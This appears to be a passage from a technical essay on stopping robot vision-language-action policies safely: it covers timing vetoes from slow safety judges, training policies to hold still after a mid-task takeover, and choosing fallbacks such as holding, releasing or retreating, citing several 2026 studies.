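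This rule never throws away a correct refusal, but it causes needless stops. Some refusals will arrive after the danger has passed, for instance when the person has already withdrawn their hand, and others will be wrong. A 20-second task with a query every two seconds has ten chances of a false stop. With a false refusal rate of 14% per query, the chance of at least one false stop would be 1 − 0.862¹⁰, or 77%, if the errors were independent, and 14% if the judge gave the same answer every time. The true figure is probably closer to 14%, because the instruction stays the same and the images change little, but *HazardArena* does not measure it.

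### Discarding answers that come too late

The software could instead ignore any answer whose chunk has ended. If the judge takes two seconds and each chunk lasts one, every answer would arrive too late to stop the robot. This rule is useful only if the answer arrives well before the robot finishes the part of the chunk it executes.

MotorMind avoids this problem by matching answers to an attempt at a step of the task, which is a longer unit than the chunk. A general-purpose vision-language model, rather than a VLA policy, divides the task into steps and controls the arm with short batches of commands, such as "move forward by 12.20 mm". During each attempt, a monitor runs on a background thread and examines new images periodically and after each motion. If it returns a STOP alert, the controller finishes the current command, discards the rest of the batch and assesses the scene again. The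 system then moves on, retries the step or makes a new plan.

An attempt can span several batches, so a two-second-old alert can still cancel the running batch if the robot is on the same attempt. When an attempt ends, the system doesn't wait for unfinished monitor calls, and it ignores their answers, so an alert about that attempt can't cancel the next one.

Stopping at the next action boundary would be faster with a VLA chunk than in MotorMind. A chunk has a boundary every 20 ms, whereas a MotorMind command that moves the arm 10 cm at 10 cm/s takes a second to finish. But an arm running a chunk is usually still moving at the boundary, so it also has to brake.

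Ignoring answers from earlier attempts makes sense when the alert concerns a motion, such as reaching for the wrong object, but less so when it concerns the object itself. Suppose the arm finishes the step "lift the bottle" after 1.5 s, and the judge's warning about bleach arrives at 2 s. The software ignores the warning and starts the step "pour into the mug" with no alert on record. The next answer arrives two seconds later, when the bottle may already be tilted. A refusal based on what an object is should therefore carry over to later steps until a newer answer lifts it.

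The evidence for the monitor itself is limited. Li and colleagues describe one run on a real xArm6 arm in which the gripper had moved above a white bowl instead of the blue cube it was meant to pick up. The monitor reported the mismatch, and the system located the cube again and finished the task. The system succeeded in 95% of 120 trials on the real arm, in half of which a person moved or replaced objects during the run. The ablation tests removed the planner, the replanning step and the final check of each step, but not the monitor, so its contribution to the success rate is unknown.

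### Holding each chunk until the judge clears it

The arm can also wait for clearance before it starts each chunk, so that every refusal reaches it at rest. The cost is speed. With synchronous execution, the arm moves for this share of the time:

share in motion = sΔt / (sΔt + inference time + answer time)

If the judge takes two seconds and inference takes 90 ms, the arm moves 32% of the time at s = 50 and 19% at s = 25. Longer chunks make this arrangement faster because the arm waits once per chunk, regardless of length.

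Each chunk also starts late, so the images used to plan and clear it are more than two seconds old by the time the arm moves. They don't show a hand that entered the scene during the wait, so this rule still needs a fast way to stop for people.

In principle, the judge could assess later chunks while the arm carries out earlier ones, which would remove the pauses, but the policy would have to plan further ahead. If computing a chunk and having the judge clear it takes 2.09 s and the robot executes one second of it, the plan has to extend 3.09 s past the images it is based on. At 50 Hz that is 155 actions, about three times the 50 that π0.5 produces. The arm would also always be acting on images at least two seconds old.

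### Waiting only at the gate

The gate in *HazardArena* delays the arm less, because the arm waits only before an irreversible action. If the bottle takes five seconds to reach the mug and the judge returns a verdict in three, the arm does not pause.

The gate will usually fall partway through a chunk, so the software has to split the chunk. Suppose action 30 would carry the bottle into the space above the mug. At 0.5 m/s and 1 cm per action, the arm needs 2.5 cm to brake, so it must begin braking after action 26. The software can release the first 26 actions and withhold the rest until the judge allows the pour. In simulation, the software can read the exact positions of the bottle and mug. A real robot would have to estimate them from its cameras, and an error of a few centimetres could let the pour begin before the gate closes.

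The gate should hold the arm when no answer arrives, as a relay on the stop input would, and check the age of any answer that does arrive. An old "allow" is riskier than an old "refuse" because a three-second-old "allow" might predate someone swapping an empty sink bowl for a mug, while an old "refuse" causes at worst a needless pause. The wrapper treats both alike and has no stated age limit. An engineer could let each "allow" expire after a few seconds and keep each "refuse" until an answer based on a newer image replaces it.

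### How early judges notice danger

A slow judge can still prevent harm if it recognises the danger several seconds ahead. Pu and colleagues tested this on 438 videos of household robots doing something unsafe, made with a physics simulator and a video generator. Annotators marked when the robot's movement in each video first pointed towards the danger, when harm became unavoidable, and when it happened. A warning counted as timely if it came after the movement first pointed towards the danger and at least 200 ms before harm became unavoidable.

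| Judge | Too early | Timely | Late, but before the harm | After the harm or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 8.7% |
| HD-Guard | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9% | 13.9% | 19.0% | 29.2% |

HD-Guard raised an alarm in 86.5% of the videos, so the alarm must have come after the harm in about 19% of all videos. Every video contains a hazard, so the table doesn't show how often these judges would interrupt safe work. The many early warnings suggest they would do so often.

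Even the timely warnings may be less useful than they look, because the models had to name the moment in the video when the hazard began, and the scores apparently leave out the time they took to answer. On average, HD-Guard's answers would arrive about 0.7 s late, since it reacts 2.39 s early but has a latency of 3.10 s, though Pu and colleagues argue that the early reaction makes up for the latency. The 200 ms allowance is also short. The kitchen arm can meet it if the veto empties the queue, since the next action boundary is at most 20 ms away and braking takes 100 ms. A veto that waits for the policy's next observation would usually take too long.

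In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) measured warning times on recordings of mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. They gave three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 2 to 32 recent frames, sometimes with distance and motion data, and asked whether the situation was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came mainly from the distance to the nearest person or obstacle.

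The best of the 96 model configurations identified only 1.06% of the unsafe frames. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views near contact may make those frames hard to classify.

The "potentially unsafe" label worked better as a warning. In two configurations, InternVL gave it before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. One of these configurations classified only 54% of all frames correctly, while always answering "safe" would have scored 72%. That configuration therefore probably warned so often that some warnings preceded an event by chance.

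Farooq and colleagues counted a warning as actionable if it came early enough to react and brake, with a margin, but no more than five seconds earlier than that. The best configuration gave 19 actionable warnings, 49 too early and 11 too late, and missed seven events. The models ran on recordings, so these lead times apparently don't include the time they needed to answer. A two-second delay would make some of the 19 warnings too late, but it would make some of the 49 early ones actionable.

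Stopping the arm on every early warning would keep it still much of the time, so a milder response makes more sense. For example, the robot could follow the chunk's path at a quarter of its planned speed while HD-Guard's larger model examines a yellow frame. The kitchen arm would then move 25 cm instead of 1 m in the two seconds before the verdict arrived.

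## What the robot does after it is told to stop

Even if the judge's refusal arrives in time and the client empties the queue at once, the policy is still running, and its next chunk starts from an image of a half-finished task. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens from that point, including with policies they had trained not to do the task.

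### Taking over partway through a task

Liu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on simulated LIBERO tasks. They chose one task to prohibit, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, and edited the policy to suppress it. They then let the original policy start the task and handed control to the edited one. An early takeover came ten steps after the gripper was first commanded to close, and a mid-task takeover came halfway between that point and the end of the task. The edited policy began with a new chunk, so no actions from the original policy were left to run.

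They compared their method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), with six others. Gradient ascent (GA) increases the policy's error on demonstrations of the prohibited task, and GradDiff does the same while also training on permitted tasks. NPO-RT and RMU adapt techniques for making language models forget. Refusal FT teaches the arm to return to its home position, and VLA-Forget updates selected parts of the network in stages. The first and last columns of the table average the paper's results over its three task groups.

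| Policy | Finishes prohibited task from the start | Finishes it after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Success on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| GA | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| GradDiff | 0.0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
| NPO-RT | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| RMU | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| Refusal FT | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
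| VLA-Forget | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| SAFI | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

When tested from the start of a task, NPO-RT keeps its other skills and almost never finishes the prohibited task. After a takeover, however, it finishes the prohibited task in nearly a third of runs.

The stove task shows the gap most clearly. Refusal FT never turned the stove on when it controlled the robot from the start, but did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and in every mid-task takeover. Its training examples for that task all began before the arm touched the stove, so it had probably never learned to turn back from a later point.

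A policy can leave the task unfinished and still produce an unsafe outcome. After a mid-task takeover, Refusal FT never put the bottle on the rack, but it dropped the bottle in 65% of runs. GA and GradDiff sent commands at the controller's limits in nearly every run. In the two task groups where Liu and colleagues tracked the held object, it ended up 64 cm away on average under GA and 72 cm under GradDiff.

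Most of the incidents behind the original policy's 12.1% came from tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, and all of those basket incidents happened in runs that finished the task. An object counts as dropped if it is unsupported more than 10 cm below its height at takeover, so letting go of it above a basket can qualify. The decrease from 12.1% to zero is therefore less informative than the comparison with Refusal FT's bottles.

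### Training a hold

SAFI starts from demonstrations of the prohibited task. It keeps the images, joint readings and instruction in each example, but replaces the eight recorded actions with a hold:

Ā(k, j) = h(j) for the six arm coordinates, j = 1 to 6

Ā(k, 7) = A(1, 7) for the gripper

Here k runs over the eight actions, A is the recorded chunk and Ā is the new target. The value h(j) means "no movement", but it is usually not zero, because the policy works with rescaled commands:

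h(j) = 2 × (0 − q₀₁) / (q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the commands for that coordinate in the training data. If they are −0.6 and 0.9, no movement becomes −0.2. A target of 0 would ask for a movement of 0.15 at every step, and the arm would drift.

The gripper repeats the first recorded command for the whole chunk, so a gripper closed around a bottle stays closed. But if the demonstrator's first action in a chunk opens the gripper, the "hold" opens it too.

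The training loss is the sum of two equally weighted errors. The first is the mean absolute difference between the policy's output and the hold on the prohibited task. The second is the difference between its output and the recorded actions on permitted tasks. The 300 training updates take about 12 minutes per prohibited task on a shared H100 GPU.

Before applying SAFI, Liu and colleagues use a script to hold the arm still, starting from the planned takeover states. They apply SAFI only if this prevents the prohibited task and causes no physical incident, so SAFI is tested only on tasks where holding still was already known to work.

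Both training errors were necessary. Without the hold examples, the policy finished the prohibited task after takeover in 99.7% of runs in one task group and 100% in another. Without the permitted-task examples, it stopped almost every prohibited run but also failed every permitted task.

The part of the demonstration that the hold examples came from also mattered, because a policy that has learned to stop in one part of a task doesn't carry that over to the rest. When the examples came only from before the gripper first closed, the policy still refused the task from the start, but after takeover it finished the task in 100% and 98.7% of runs in the two groups. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole demonstration cut this to 0.6% in both groups.

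All these results come from simulation, with one policy family and one training run per setting. Almost all of SAFI's remaining completions came from one task, in which the arm picks up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish and puts it on the plate. SAFI finished that task in 27.5% of mid-task takeovers. The gripper rule may partly explain this, since a bowl released just above the plate completes the task.

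### Asking the policy to stay still

A simpler approach is to leave the policy unchanged and change its instruction. One version gives the robot an empty instruction, on the assumption that a robot with no command does nothing. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, using six trained policies in a simulated LIBERO kitchen with ten possible tasks. They ran each policy for 200 episodes with an empty instruction, and the arm moved in every episode.

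| Policy | Completed some task under an empty instruction |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's version | 43.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% |

SmolVLA's gripper went to the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes, so its low figure doesn't mean that it waited. The other policies each tended to do one or two particular tasks. π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate.

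Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six. The two versions of GR00T still completed a task in 61% and 73% of episodes when given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese." Software can also replace a blank instruction with a new one. For example, LeRobot's version of GR00T N1.7 replaces it with "Perform the task."

These episodes all began with an empty instruction, so they don't directly show what happens when someone blanks it halfway through. A smaller measurement suggests that the robot would carry on. Jang and colleagues gave their GR00T policy different instructions with the same image and compared the chunks it produced. At the first image, only 11.1% of the pairs were as similar as two random samples for the same instruction. At step 75, when the robot had already touched an object in most episodes, 94.6% were, so the instruction had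 almost no influence on the motion by then.

*DeRail* (2026), a paper on changing instructions mid-task, tested a stop command. The researchers fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short examples that paired the instruction "remain still" with no movement. They then let the model start each of ten tasks, discarded its queued actions at one of five moments and switched the instruction to "remain still". Over the next 100 steps, about five seconds, the gripper travelled an average of 41 cm and ended an average of 23 cm from its position at the switch. In all 50 runs it ended at least 10 cm away.

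The researchers attribute this to the images, because in demonstrations a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it. In one test with the original OpenVLA-OFT, they gave the instruction "remain still" when the gripper was partway to a bowl, and the robot lifted the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked everything in the images except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17. When they instead hid the robot and froze the wrist camera's image, it never lifted the bowl.

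They also measured how well π0.5 distinguished four different instructions internally. With the gripper close to a bottle, the part that processes language kept about 95% of the separation it had shown earlier in the motion, while the part that generates actions kept less than 20%.

SAFI did much better than *DeRail* with the same policy family, which suggests that a policy can learn to stop mid-task with suitable training examples. SAFI's examples cover the whole prohibited task and pair its usual instruction with replacement actions. In *DeRail*, a new instruction had to override images that the policy still associated with grasping under the old instructions. The two studies also differ in tasks and amount of training, so it is uncertain whether the examples explain the gap.

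The *DeRail* results also weaken the case for passing a veto to the policy as a new task. Policies in the CALVIN-MAX test completed most of the new instructions they received mid-motion, but in *DeRail*'s CALVIN test π0.5 completed only 23.3% when the switch came 9 to 15 steps into the task and 0.8% when it came 21 to 27 steps in. The two tests differ in tasks and training, but a new instruction seems to help less when the veto arrives later.

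*DeRail* proposes Counterfactual Action Steering, which runs the policy under the new instruction and under the instructions it might drift back to, then pushes the motion away from the latter. This raised π0.5's success rate from 5.8% to 54.6% when the instruction changed 15 to 21 steps in. The method suits a change of task better than a stop. In its simplest version, the final action is the new action plus 0.6 times the difference between the new and old actions. If the policy correctly responded to "remain still" with no movement, the correction would drive the arm backwards at 60% of its old speed.

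### A trained hold or a scripted one

A script outside the policy can also hold the robot still by replacing every action with a command to stay put. Liu and colleagues compared SAFI with such a script on four bowl tasks after mid-task takeovers, first over 220 steps (about 11 seconds) and then over 440 (about 22 seconds).

| | Scripted hold | SAFI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the prohibited task by step 220 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
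| Finished it by step 440 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Bowl's distance from takeover position, step 220 | 2.4 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Bowl's distance from takeover position, step 440 | 2.4 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Gripper still touching the bowl, step 440 | 100% | 83.1% |

The script did better on every measure, but the test included only tasks on which a scripted hold worked. SAFI's arm also kept drifting, because SAFI computes a new chunk every eight steps and small errors add up. On the task with the bowl between the plate and the small dish, the gripper had lost contact by step 440 in 67.5% of runs, but the robot had finished the task in only 37.5%. In the remaining 30%, it apparently let go of the bowl somewhere else. None of these runs counted as an incident, presumably because the bowl fell less than 10 cm.

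Jang and colleagues found similar drift when they trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. None of the three trained versions completed a task in 1,800 episodes, but how still they stayed depended on the random seed used in training. One version stayed within 5 cm in at least 87.5% of episodes for every type of input. Another did so in only 1% to 57% of episodes, depending on the input. All three moved in every episode when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

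A scripted hold can fail in ways that have nothing to do with learning:

- It can use the wrong command, such as zeros for an arm that expects absolute positions.
- It can set the gripper wrongly. In one of their tests, Jang and colleagues used a hold that keeps the arm still with the gripper open. That is harmless before a task begins, but halfway through a bottle task it would drop the bottle.
- It depends on a veto. If the judge misses the bleach, the script never starts.
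- It lasts only as long as the software keeps the veto active.

A trained hold doesn't depend on a veto, so it could prevent some hazards that the judge misses. But someone must foresee the prohibited task and collect demonstrations of it, and the edited policy may fail in states those demonstrations don't cover. The bleach case is harder because pouring water from a similar bottle is fine. SAFI would have to learn the difference from the images, and Liu and colleagues did not test a prohibition that depends on what is in the container.

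An engineer could also keep the edited policy in reserve and switch to it when a veto arrives, as in the takeover tests. SAFI learns to do what the script does, so switching after a veto would add a possible failure without improving the response. A trained fallback would be more useful if it did something a fixed script cannot, such as putting the bottle down.

### When holding still is wrong

SAFI's applicability check excludes the cases where a late veto is hardest to handle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists some of them, including robots that are balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. The table covers five situations.

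| Situation | Hold | Release | Move away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright bottle in the gripper | Safe | The bottle falls | Usually safe |
| Bottle tilted over a mug | The bleach keeps pouring | The bottle falls as well | Works if the bottle turns upright first |
| Hand pinned under the gripper | The pressure continues | Doesn't help, since the arm is pressing | Frees the hand if the direction is right |
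| Hot pan above a lit burner | The pan keeps heating | The pan falls or spills | Needs a clear, heatproof place to put it |
| Humanoid in mid-step | The robot may fall | Doesn't restore balance | Needs a balance controller |

According to *Physical AI*, choosing a fallback requires a hazard analysis of the particular system, along with checks that its sensors, motors and load support will work when the fallback runs.

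Holding the arm still can be a poor choice even when it is physically safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates an arm that can short-circuit a battery by carrying a metal object too close to both terminals. A filter looks three steps ahead and replaces any action that would bring the object too close. With the same safety margin, holding cut task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, and it did not reduce the hazard. A likely reason is that the scene doesn't change while the arm is held, so the policy keeps outputting the same forbidden motion. Two other fallbacks, which changed the policy's action as little as possible, left more of the hazard than retreating did.

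Cao and colleagues could choose a retreat direction because the simulator gave them the exact positions of the object and terminals. A robot in a kitchen would have to find free space with its own sensors, and the person may be standing behind the arm. Retracing the arm's recent path is a reasonable first choice because that path was clear a moment ago. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses this idea in a sequence of fallbacks. The robot first brakes, then reverses its recent motion until it reaches a state with a safe action available, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a human to take control.

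If the robot is pouring bleach when it is told to stop, playing the tilt backwards would turn the bottle upright without any help from the policy. The proposed order assumes that braking is safe in every state, but braking mid-pour would leave the bleach flowing, so the reversal would have to come first. The reversal would also need its own gripper rule, because reversing a recent grasp would open the fingers.

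*RoboHarn-Evo* (2026), which generates recovery procedures for robot arms, recommends releasing an unstable grasp before a large retreat when that makes the motion safer. If the gripper fails to open, the procedure avoids repeated forceful motion. Releasing first suits an object that is already slipping close to the table, but it would be wrong for a full bottle held high above it. The software therefore needs information about how secure the grasp is and what lies under the object before it chooses whether to release first.

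For a humanoid, the fallback is a controller in its own right. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, used one that brings a Unitree G1 to a stable stance with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. It doesn't succeed from every state, so they trained a network to estimate

V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the stance in time, with no fall or forbidden collision | the fallback starts in state x)

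The fallback was run in simulation from states recorded on the real robot, and each run was labelled a success or a failure. V estimates whether the fallback can stop the robot safely from its current state. If V falls below a chosen threshold, the robot starts the fallback immediately, while it can still stop safely. The estimate holds only for that fallback, because a different controller would have a different set of safe states.

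The same question could apply to an arm holding a bottle. The arm can safely hold still until it starts to tilt the bottle, so this kind of monitor could help decide where to place the gate where the arm waits for the judge.
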